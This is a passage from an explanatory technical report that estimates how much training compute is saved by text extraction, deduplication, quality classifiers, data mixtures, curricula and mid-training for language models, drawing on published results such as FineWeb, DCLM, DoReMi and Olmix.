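The reference also performs worse if its settings are wrong. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move after each batch. Chen and colleagues tested a modified Transformer whose loss was 0.022 lower than the standard model's when each had its own tuned settings. When both used the standard model's settings, the difference shrank to 0.014, so the borrowed settings hid more than a third of the gain. Over a range of budgets, the borrowed settings also made a growing multiplier look constant. The same errors can occur in a comparison of two datasets if a team tunes the learning rate on one and uses it for both.

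Careful tuning can almost eliminate a difference between models. *Physics of Language Models* reports this effect for differences between architectures, in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. It also warns that a single run can produce an unusually good checkpoint by chance.

Tuning for the lowest loss does not always give the best benchmark score. *ArchSpace* (2026) tried several learning rates and batch sizes for a 1-billion-parameter model. All the final losses were within 1% of the lowest, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest score.

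Comparing a checkpoint from the middle of one run with the end of another also distorts the multiplier. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model noticeably. In the invented example, the model trained on the old dataset scored 50% at the end of a run of 100 billion tokens, while the one trained on the new dataset reached 50% after 25 billion. If the new run was meant to continue to 100 billion, its learning rate was still high at that point, and a run planned to stop at 25 billion would have scored better.

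Suppose finishing a run properly adds 2 points, and scores rise 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A finished run on the new data would then need only about 10 billion tokens to reach 50%, so the true multiplier is 10 rather than 4. If the team instead takes the new dataset's final score and looks for the point at which an unfinished run on the old data reaches it, the comparison overstates the multiplier, which would appear to be 25. The team can avoid both errors by training a separate run for each length, or by lowering the learning rate from each checkpoint before testing it.

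The way a training run ends can affect results even when the data is the same. *Puro-2B* (2026) compares two versions of a model that used the same data in the last phase of pretraining. One was trained on the text in a uniform order while the learning rate fell. The other, which had more of the best text near the end and averaged several checkpoints, did better on the benchmarks.

### Measuring how much a filter slows learning

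The same kind of calculation can measure how much harder a filter makes a subject to learn. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to keep models from learning medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous subjects such as bioweapons. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with and without its medical content, and measured the loss of each on the same medical articles. Loss is a suitable measure because they wanted to know how well the models predict that text.

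Their loss-matching method starts with a filtered model that used compute C_f and reached some loss on the medical articles. From the curve of the unfiltered models, they estimate the smaller compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss. The slowdown is

C_f / C_b

This is the inverse of the multiplier, so a slowdown of 30 means that the filtered data have a multiplier of 1/30 for medicine.

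For the largest models, removing whole medical documents gave a slowdown of about 30×, while removing individual medical tokens wherever they occurred gave one of over 7,000×. A document filter misses the medical text in the many documents that contain a little of it but are mainly about something else. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute than the unfiltered models' loss did.

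The 7,000× figure is probably less certain than the 30×. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would then be smaller than any in the series, so the estimate appears to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model. The benchmarks still support a large effect. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, while token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no effect on other subjects.

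## How much compute do filtering, deduplication and quality classifiers save?

Very little of what a web crawler collects ends up in a good training set. Mohri and colleagues applied several standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl and measured the share of tokens that remained. Keeping only English pages left 28%. The full set of rules behind RefinedWeb, a web dataset made for the Falcon language models, left 13%. Deduplication and a quality classifier then reduced the share to 2.1%.

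A page has to get through text extraction, simple rules, deduplication and the classifier to be part of that 2.1%. Researchers can estimate how much compute each stage saves by training identical models on the text from before and after it.

### Extracting the text

Common Crawl distributes every page both as its original HTML and as plain text. The plain text is easier to use but still contains a lot of boilerplate, such as menus. While building FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, compared this plain text with text that a separate program had extracted from the HTML. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens of each, and the models trained on the extracted text did clearly better.

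Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *DataComp-LM*. DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a testbed in which everyone trains the same models in the same way and only the data differ. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens and five standard training runs, for models with 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main score is the average on the 22 CORE tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on Common Crawl's own plain text, while models of the same size trained on text from two better extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

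In the same study, models trained on RefinedWeb scored 25.1 with 1.4 billion parameters and 36.9 with 6.9 billion. The larger model took about 24 times as much compute, so the score rose by 8.6 points for each tenfold increase. At this rate, better extraction has a multiplier of 2.5 to 2.8, a large saving for a step that involves no judgement about which pages are good. The estimate is rough because it relies on only two model sizes.

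### How MinHash finds near-copies

After extraction, FineWeb's first rules drop adult websites, pages that do not look like English and pages with a lot of repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remain, many of them in copies or near-copies of other pages. Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long, so most developers use a shortcut called MinHash.

MinHash treats a page as a set of 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of 5-grams they share, divided by the number of different 5-grams across both pages. If two pages each have 350 different 5-grams and share 300 of them, there are 350 + 350 − 300 = 400 across both, so s is 300/400, or 0.75.

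A hash function turns each 5-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that 5-gram. The program computes these numbers for each page and keeps only the smallest. Each 5-gram in the combined set from two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two pages have the same minimum only if they share that 5-gram, which happens with probability s.

FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the resulting 112 minimums into 14 buckets of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if they agree on all 8 minimums in at least one bucket. The probability of a match follows in four steps:

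- All 8 minimums in a given bucket agree with probability s⁸.
- A given bucket fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸.
- All 14 buckets fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.
- At least one bucket matches with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

At a similarity of 0.75, s⁸ is 0.100 and the probability of a match is 77%. RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 buckets of 20, for which the same reasoning gives 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰:

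| Similarity | FineWeb (14 buckets of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 buckets of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

RefinedWeb's settings separate near-copies from merely similar pages more sharply, but they need 80 times as many hashes. Penedo and colleagues judged that the computing and storage saved by using fewer hashes were worth some mistakes near the threshold. With either version, the program looks up which pages have an identical bucket, joins them into clusters and keeps one page from each, so it never compares pages pair by pair.

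### Deduplicating one crawl or all of them

Common Crawl revisits many pages, so most of FineWeb's duplicates lie in different crawls. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, working from the newest to the oldest. This reduced the data from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved the models, which they trained on 350 billion tokens and which still scored far below a model trained on RefinedWeb. They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on this data matched the RefinedWeb model.

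To find out why, they looked at a crawl from 2013. Deduplication across crawls had removed about 90% of it, leaving 31 billion tokens. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, after deduplicating the removed text within the crawl. The model trained on the removed text performed better. On inspection, the remaining text also had more adverts, keyword lists and bad formatting.

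The procedure kept a page from 2013 only if no later crawl contained a copy. Useful pages are probably more likely to stay online for years, in which case the procedure removed good pages from the old crawls and left the junk. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

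To find new filtering rules, they compared the 2013 text deduplicated on its own with the worse version deduplicated across crawls. They computed over 50 statistics for each and looked for values that were common only in the worse version. They chose three of 16 candidate rules, which drop a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 point. A similar older rule, which drops every line without final punctuation, removed 30% of the tokens by itself.

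Deduplicating each crawl separately may not remain the better choice in much longer runs, since larger samples contain more duplicates. If all the crawls were identical, a model that read all 20 trillion tokens would see each page about 100 times. Some later datasets therefore remove duplicates across crawls, then repeat selected documents on purpose. *K2-V2* (2025) describes doing this over 99 crawls and gives control over repetition as the main benefit. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, uses the number of copies of a document to decide how often to repeat it. Deduplication alone helped some languages much more than others, but deliberate repetition helped even the languages that had gained little from deduplication. The number of copies seems to carry some information about quality, which plain deduplication discards.

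*FLUX* (2026) reports how much each stage of a data pipeline from the company BluBridge contributed. A model with 530 million parameters scored 41.2 when trained on the extracted text, 42.4 after rules were applied, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after the quality classifier. Deduplication added about 3 points, slightly more than the classifier and over twice as much as the rules. The dataset came from only two crawls, which the pipeline deduplicated together.

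### How the classifiers learn what to keep

Simple rules can recognise a list of keywords, but not a fluent page with no useful content. Quality classifiers are trained on examples to recognise such pages, and two datasets from 2024 showed that this can work well.

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. To train the classifier, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They told it to award points for features such as a clear style and concepts from the school curriculum. They emphasised primary and middle school because the model might otherwise have given high scores to very technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers.

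Scoring 15 trillion tokens with such a large model would have taken a huge amount of compute, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller one to imitate its scores. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a linear formula predicts the score from those numbers. They fitted the formula to 410,000 of the scored pages and checked it on the other 50,000. Keeping pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb.

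The DCLM classifier is even simpler. It uses fastText, which classifies a page by its words and word pairs, without a large neural network. Li and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier scores every page by how much it resembles the good examples, and DCLM keeps the top 10%.

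Li and colleagues compared this classifier with other ways to choose pages. All the models had 1.4 billion parameters and read the same number of tokens:

| Way of choosing pages | CORE score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Pages to which many others link (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meaning (SemDedup) | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model if the page is useful | 28.6 |
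| Pages that a small model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Pages whose words are among a model's likeliest guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Three of the seven methods did worse than no further selection. The fastText classifier's 2.7-point lead is equivalent to using about twice the compute, given a gain of 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

The examples of good text used to train the classifier mattered more than the type of classifier. A 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 when its training text was selected by a fastText classifier trained on instructions and explanations. The score was 37.5 when the classifier was trained on a mixture like the one used for GPT-3, and 35.7 when it was trained on Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20% of text instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality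 helped little in picking good training text.

Most of these comparisons used small models, but the ranking of datasets changed little with model size. Across ten datasets, scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion.

### The savings reported in 2024

In the best-known result for FineWeb-Edu, a model trained on it reached 33.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions, after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next-best dataset on this test, needed 300 billion tokens to match that score, a multiplier of about 8. Both models were partway through runs of 350 billion tokens, and the learning rate was much higher at 38 billion than at 300 billion, so the comparison probably understates the saving on MMLU.

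Comparing with FineWeb itself isolates the effect of the classifier. The model trained on FineWeb reached about 33% on MMLU after the full 350 billion tokens, so the classifier reduced the compute needed on this test by at least a factor of 9. But random guessing scores 25%, and these models were only 8 or 9 points above that.

The same classifier made models better at predicting research papers but worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Penedo and colleagues' results correspond to a loss on research papers of about 2.33 with FineWeb-Edu and 2.50 with FineWeb. On ordinary web pages, the loss was 2.91 with FineWeb-Edu and 2.67 with FineWeb. Models trained on FineWeb also do better on some benchmarks about everyday situations. The saving of about 1.5× that Chen and colleagues projected on the broader CORE tasks is therefore a better guide to FineWeb-Edu's general value than the 8× on MMLU.

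DCLM's dataset, DCLM-Baseline, was better still. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion of its tokens outscored one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu on CORE (44.1 against 41.9) and MMLU (38.3 against 37.3), so the multiplier over FineWeb-Edu was more than 2. The comparison is fairly clean because Li and colleagues trained both models.

Their headline claims compare DCLM with models from Meta, which trained on private data:

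| Model | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM 7B, short run | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |
| DCLM 7B, long run | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2 | 46.3 |

The short run nearly matched Llama 2 on CORE with a seventh of the tokens and, because the models are about the same size, about a seventh of the compute. It did better on MMLU but worse on the full set of 53 tasks. A multiplier of 7 is therefore reasonable for CORE, too low for MMLU and too high for the full set. The multiplier also includes the effect of every difference between the two training recipes, not only the filtering.

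The comparison with Llama 3 is weaker. The 6.6-fold saving comes from the 6ND rule, since 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens is 6.6 times 7 billion × 2.6 trillion. But the DCLM model scored lower on all three measures, by 2.5 points on MMLU. Its training data also included code and mathematics, with a richer mixture at the end, so the filtered web text does not account for the whole result.

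The difference in scores matters more than it seems to, because both models were trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal: almost 1,900 per parameter for Llama 3 8B and about 370 for the DCLM model. Under the refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, moving from the smaller run to the larger one on the same data would take 6.6 times the compute and lower the loss by only about 0.04. Closing even a small gap in performance could therefore require much of the compute supposedly saved.

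The results do not seem to depend on leaked test questions. Li and colleagues searched for pages that contained a question from MMLU or HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions) along with at least one of the question's possible answers. After they deleted the matching text and retrained the model, the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 and the HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4. Exact copies therefore do not explain the scores, though the search could have missed reworded questions.

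### Newer filters

Choosing good examples for a classifier used to involve much guesswork, because checking each choice meant training a new model. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, found a check that uses less compute. They take a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and train it on 10 billion more, with the candidate text making up 30% of the mixture. If the model's scores improve more than with the usual mixture, the candidate text is probably good. This takes about 110 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, compared with about 1,200 hours to train a new model on 100 billion tokens.

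Wang and colleagues used the check to choose among textbooks, synthetic lessons, instructions and highly rated web pages, then trained a fastText classifier on the ones they chose. The resulting dataset, Ultra-FineWeb, has about a trillion English tokens. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 45.9 on nine benchmarks with Ultra-FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 with FineWeb. The paper does not convert these scores into compute. If scores rise 5 to 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, matching Ultra-FineWeb's score would take 1.4 to 1.8 times as much compute with FineWeb-Edu and 2.3 to 5.3 times as much with FineWeb. Unlike FineWeb-Edu, Ultra-FineWeb roughly matched or beat FineWeb on all nine benchmarks.

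*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, takes the opposite approach and builds a classifier from the benchmarks themselves. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), converts 10 million web pages and the training questions of ten benchmarks into embeddings. It ranks the pages by their similarity to each question, then scores each page by its best rank for any question. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top 10% and selects similar pages from the whole pool.

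This study has the best measurements of any filter here, because the researchers trained more than 500 models, 53 on each dataset, and fitted curves to the results. BETR's compute multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 2.1 overall, with 1.8 on DCLM's pool and 2.5 on a pool from Nvidia. Its multiplier over unfiltered text was 4.7 on both pools. "Unfiltered" here means before the classifier was applied, since both pools had already been through text extraction and rule-based filtering.

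Dividing these figures gives a second estimate of the older DCLM classifier's multiplier, about 2.6 (4.7/1.8) on DCLM's pool and about 1.9 (4.7/2.5) on Nvidia's. Both are close to the multiplier of 2 from the CORE scores, so a good general classifier seems to cut training compute by a factor of about two to three.

The extra gain from BETR is less general. On Nvidia's pool, its multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for ARC-Easy but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that filtering helps most with knowledge that is concentrated in particular pages. On 39 other benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on BETR's selection scored 44.2, while one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3. When the researchers built the classifier from those 39 benchmarks instead, the BETR model did only slightly better than the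 DCLM-Baseline one, scoring 46.4 against 46.3 on the 39 benchmarks and 65.0 against 64.8 on the original ten.

More accurate classifiers did not produce better models. A language model with 302 million parameters recognised the top pages 82% of the time and fastText 75%, but the pages fastText chose gave slightly better results. The researchers could not explain this. The result is consistent with DCLM's comparison, in which fastText also beat more elaborate methods.

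*FLUX* combines the two approaches by keeping a page if either the DCLM classifier or a BETR classifier accepts it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data needed 34.4% less compute to match the score of one trained on DCLM data, a multiplier of 1.5. However, the BETR classifier was trained using the training questions of the same nine benchmarks that make up the score, so the saving on other tasks may be smaller. Filters can also be hard to compare when they use different language models to rate pages. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports better results than FineWeb-Edu's method but calls the comparison inconclusive for this reason.

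Strict filters also leave less text. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM (2025) note in *GneissWeb* that datasets such as FineWeb-Edu discard around 90% of their source, while developers now train large models on more than 10 trillion tokens. The team therefore designed a looser filter that combines two fastText classifiers with measures of readability and unusual text. It keeps about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and improved the average score on 11 benchmarks by 2.7 points. Looser filters may also suit large runs better because the Apple researchers found that the best share to keep grows with compute, and Mohri and colleagues found that with enough compute, using no filter can be best.

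### What the filtering costs

A multiplier for filtering usually leaves out the compute that the filter itself uses. A classifier only has to run forward, which takes a third as many operations per parameter as training. If the classifier has M parameters, the model has N, and the filter keeps a fraction k of the pool for a single pass, the cost of filtering as a share of training compute is

M/(3 × N × k)

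A classifier with 100 million parameters that keeps a tenth of the pool adds about 5% to the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5% for a 70-billion-parameter model. This overhead rises as the filter gets stricter, because the classifier has to process the pages it rejects too.

Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100 hours to classify FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Based on DCLM's training times, training a 7-billion-parameter model once on the 1.3 trillion tokens they kept would take about 35,000 H100 hours, so the filtering would add 17%. If the dataset were never used again, this would reduce a compute multiplier of 2 to about 1.7. A fastText classifier avoids nearly all of this extra compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that it can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs.

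*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful accounting of the compute a filter uses, though its filters were meant to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons, not to save compute. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP. The filter that used the most compute took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% as much. Using a large language model to generate examples for the classifier took about half of that.

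The filter took little compute partly because a keyword search first set aside the 92% of documents that had almost no suspicious terms, so the classifier did not have to process them. If it had processed every document, this step alone might have taken about 2.9% of the training compute, judging by the number of documents. A quality filter cannot skip documents in this way.

Finding a good filter can take far more compute than running it. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to design FineWeb, which took about 80,000 H100 hours. That is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, by DCLM's timings. A developer who trains one small model would never save that much compute, but anyone can download FineWeb, so many developers share the benefit.

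## How much do the mixture and order of training data save?

After filtering, a developer must still choose the proportions of text from each source, the order in which the model trains on it, and which text to save for mid-training. In published comparisons, better proportions have cut the training steps needed by a factor of two to three, though against weak baselines. If the model and batch size stay the same, compute falls by the same factor. Studies of ordering text from easy to hard report smaller savings, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, under conditions that most developers avoid. For mid-training, nearly all the published gains are differences in score or loss rather than compute savings.

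### Setting the proportions with small models

Training a full-sized model on every candidate mixture would take far too much compute, so researchers train small "proxy" models instead. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used two, each with 280 million parameters. They trained the first on a default mixture. While the second trained, an algorithm compared the two models' losses on each source after every batch and raised the share of sources on which the second model was furthest behind. Text that is simply unpredictable gains little weight this way, because both models do badly on it. The researchers used the average proportions over that run as the mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters.

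On the Pile, which has 22 sources, the large model took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy it reached in 200,000 with the default mixture. Xie and colleagues give the saving as 2.6×. The two proxies used 8% as much compute as the large model's full run, so the multiplier would be about 2.2 for a developer who used the mixture only once.

The Pile's default proportions were easy to improve on, since its creators had chosen them by judgement. DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the combined share of two collections of research papers, arXiv and PubMed Central, from 21% to under 1%. The new mixture lowered the loss on all 22 sources, including the ones it had cut, so the gain does not just reflect the choice of benchmarks. The effect was smaller on GLaM, a Google dataset with eight sources. The first round of DoReMi did about as well as giving every source an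 equal share, and a second round did as well as proportions that Google had tuned on the benchmarks.

Most later methods train many proxies. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes the best-known one, RegMix, which trains a small model on each of many random mixtures. RegMix then fits a statistical model that predicts a small model's result from the proportions in its mixture, and uses those predictions to find a good mixture. This works only if mixtures that are relatively good for a small model are also relatively good for a large one.

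Ai2 tested that assumption while developing *Olmix*, its method for the Olmo 3 models. The ranking of mixtures by models with 1 million parameters had a correlation of only 0.73 with the ranking at 1 billion parameters. With 30-million-parameter proxies the correlation was about 0.90. Roughly three proxy runs per source were enough. For each test, *Olmix* predicts the loss on the correct answers as

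c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the proportions of the m sources, and the proxy runs determine the other constants. It then looks for the proportions with the lowest average prediction, with a small penalty for straying far from the sources' natural sizes. It also limits how often any source repeats. Otherwise it might recommend 40% code when only 5% of the available text is code, which in a run as long as the whole collection would mean eight passes through the code.

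In its main test, *Olmix* trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens from 64 sources. With the best mixture, the model took about 20,000 steps to match the final result of training on the natural proportions for 61,000 steps, a multiplier of 3.05. This is probably an overestimate, because Ai2 used the same tests to choose the mixture and to judge it, and took the best of three attempts. The natural proportions are also a weak baseline, because they don't reflect how useful each source is for those tests, many of which involve mathematics or code.

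Training the proxies also took compute. Each had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, which takes 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 272 runs used to choose the mixture therefore took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a quarter of the compute for the full 1-billion-parameter run. If the mixture were used for only that model, including the proxy runs would lower the multiplier to about 1.7. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, the same proxies would add less than 0.1% to the training compute.

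Other recent papers report better scores but no multiplier. In *RegMix-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the proportions change during training, based on the losses recorded while the proxies trained. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens of the Pile, their method beat RegMix and DoReMi on 13 tasks, and it still beat RegMix with a quarter as many proxies. CLIMB trains fewer but larger proxies and concentrates later ones on the mixtures that look promising. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small proxies become inaccurate when the target includes mathematics and code, because they have had too little training to show any skill. Measuring the probability of the correct answer, as *Olmix* does, should reduce this problem.

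### Mixing after good filtering

Developers have long added Wikipedia, books and code to web text on the assumption that these are better than the average web page. Li and colleagues tested this with 1.4-billion-parameter models. They compared four sets of web text, each used alone and then with a third of the tokens replaced by text from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub:

| Web text | CORE score alone | CORE score with other sources |
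|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama (web part) | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Adding the other sources helped less when the web text was already better, and it made the best set, DCLM-Baseline, worse. In the same study, scores rose by 8.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, adding the sources to C4 improves the score as much as using about 1.8 times the compute, while adding them to DCLM-Baseline raises the compute needed for the same score by a factor of about 1.4. So the savings from filtering and mixing overlap. However, CORE mostly tests language understanding, and Li and colleagues found that their models were weaker at code and mathematics, which specialised text can improve.

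Combining two filtered datasets gives a smaller benefit. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline or a blend of the two. FineWeb-Edu did better on the exam-style questions of MMLU (37.5 against 35.5), while DCLM did better on everyday reasoning in CommonsenseQA (40.1 against 36.2). A blend of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM scored 37.0 on MMLU and 38.5 on CommonsenseQA.

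Averaged over the six benchmarks that Ben Allal and colleagues report, the blend of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM scored 52.0, while each dataset alone scored about 51.5. That difference may well be noise, since a blend with the proportions reversed scored 50.9, below either dataset alone. The researchers nevertheless switched to the reversed proportions after 8 trillion tokens, when new tests suggested that more DCLM would slightly improve MMLU. A clearer advantage of blending is that the two datasets together hold 5.1 trillion tokens, so a long run needs fewer passes through the same text.

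### Ordering text from easy to hard

A curriculum presents the same kind of text in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. This requires a measure of difficulty. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, tried six, including a document's length, its readability, the variety of its vocabulary and how much a compression program can shrink it. In one version, they sorted all the documents strictly by difficulty. In another, they divided the documents into ten groups of increasing difficulty and shuffled each group. In a third, the model went through all ten groups in order ten times, with new text each time.

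The main experiments used a 500-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens. The best curricula took 18% to 45% fewer steps to match or nearly match the randomly ordered baseline, which gives multipliers of 1.2 to 1.8. The 45% saving was for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. The largest saving for matching that score fully was 41.7%, from the third version with compressibility as the measure of difficulty.

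These are the best results from 30 combinations of measure and ordering, and some of the others did no better than random order. Strict sorting gained most of its advantage before about 4 billion tokens, after which the advantage narrowed. Sorting by how badly an existing model predicts each document helped early in training but did harm later, perhaps because many of the "hardest" documents were noisy. Zhang and colleagues also tried using a curriculum for only the first part of training and then switching to random order, and they report lasting improvements of up to 3.5%.

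These savings probably would not carry over to a large run. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that training stability differed between random and sorted orders, but less so in larger models. Sorting the Pile by difficulty also changes when the model reads each source, so the study could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of source order. And Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, whereas developers normally lower it during training.

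### Why a falling learning rate can waste good text

By the end of a normal run the learning rate is close to zero, so a developer who sorts text from worst to best shows the model the best text when its weights can hardly change. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that this ordering clearly beat random order under a constant learning rate, but the advantage shrank when the learning rate fell as usual.

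Keeping the learning rate constant is the obvious fix, but it gives up a large saving. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter while lowering the learning rate to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. That is a multiplier of at least 2.5, larger than for any curriculum above.

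Luo and colleagues instead lowered the learning rate only moderately and averaged the last few checkpoints. Averaging removes some of the noise that lowering the learning rate further would have removed. Combined with sorted data, this improved the average benchmark score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens by 1.64% over random order. They report the gain only as a score, not as compute saved.

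High-quality text may help most if it comes before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on each of its training batches, in order. A low loss means the model has retained that batch well. When the learning rate drops in sudden steps, the lowest loss can be on batches from well before the end. Models that received the same high-quality text at different times did best when it came at that low point.

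### Saving the best text for mid-training

Mid-training usually combines better text with a falling learning rate, so a simple before-and-after comparison measures their combined effect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that mid-training raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 53.0 to 62.9, above the 58.9 that the 13-billion-parameter model scored before its own mid-training. Gains were smaller for larger models, falling from 11.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 7.0 at 32 billion.

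The same work includes a control that separates the two effects. Starting from one checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the developers lowered the learning rate to zero over 50 billion more tokens of different text:

| Text used in mid-training | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
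| Ordinary pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Better web text, code and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 28.5 |
| Better web text, reference works and more mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 52.0 |

On the multiple-choice tests, training on ordinary text gained 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the best mixture. Those 50 billion tokens of ordinary text were only about 1% more data, so the falling learning rate must explain nearly all of the 4.4 points. On school mathematics, the whole gain came from the better text. More ordinary text did not improve the mathematics score at all, so we cannot estimate how much of it would match the better text, which makes it hard to state a multiplier for mid-training.

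*SmolLM2* has no such control. Ben Allal and colleagues saved their best mathematics data for the last trillion of 11 trillion tokens, while the learning rate fell to zero, and the average mathematics score rose from 7.3 to 22.1. For two smaller models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, they found that using good text from the start worked better.

Several studies from 2026 look for the best way to match the order of the training text to the learning rate. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) added more curated text in the last tenth of training. This helped when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then fell quickly, but hurt slightly when the rate fell gradually throughout training.

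*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested combinations of the two schedules in over 250 runs, mostly with mathematics as the special text. Introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with ordinary web text worked better if the learning rate fell throughout the final phase, while saving all the mathematics for the end worked better if the rate stayed constant. Keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics arrived and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps worked best. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing.

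Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, changed the batch size instead. Smaller batches give more updates from the same text but make each update noisier, which matters less if the text is clean. Their schedule shrinks the batches when training reaches the high-quality text and enlarges them again at the end. A mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters scored 1.7 points higher with this schedule than with a learning rate that falls late, and 3.0 points higher than with one that falls gradually. All three studies report scores or losses, not compute saved.

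### Comparing sources with what they cost

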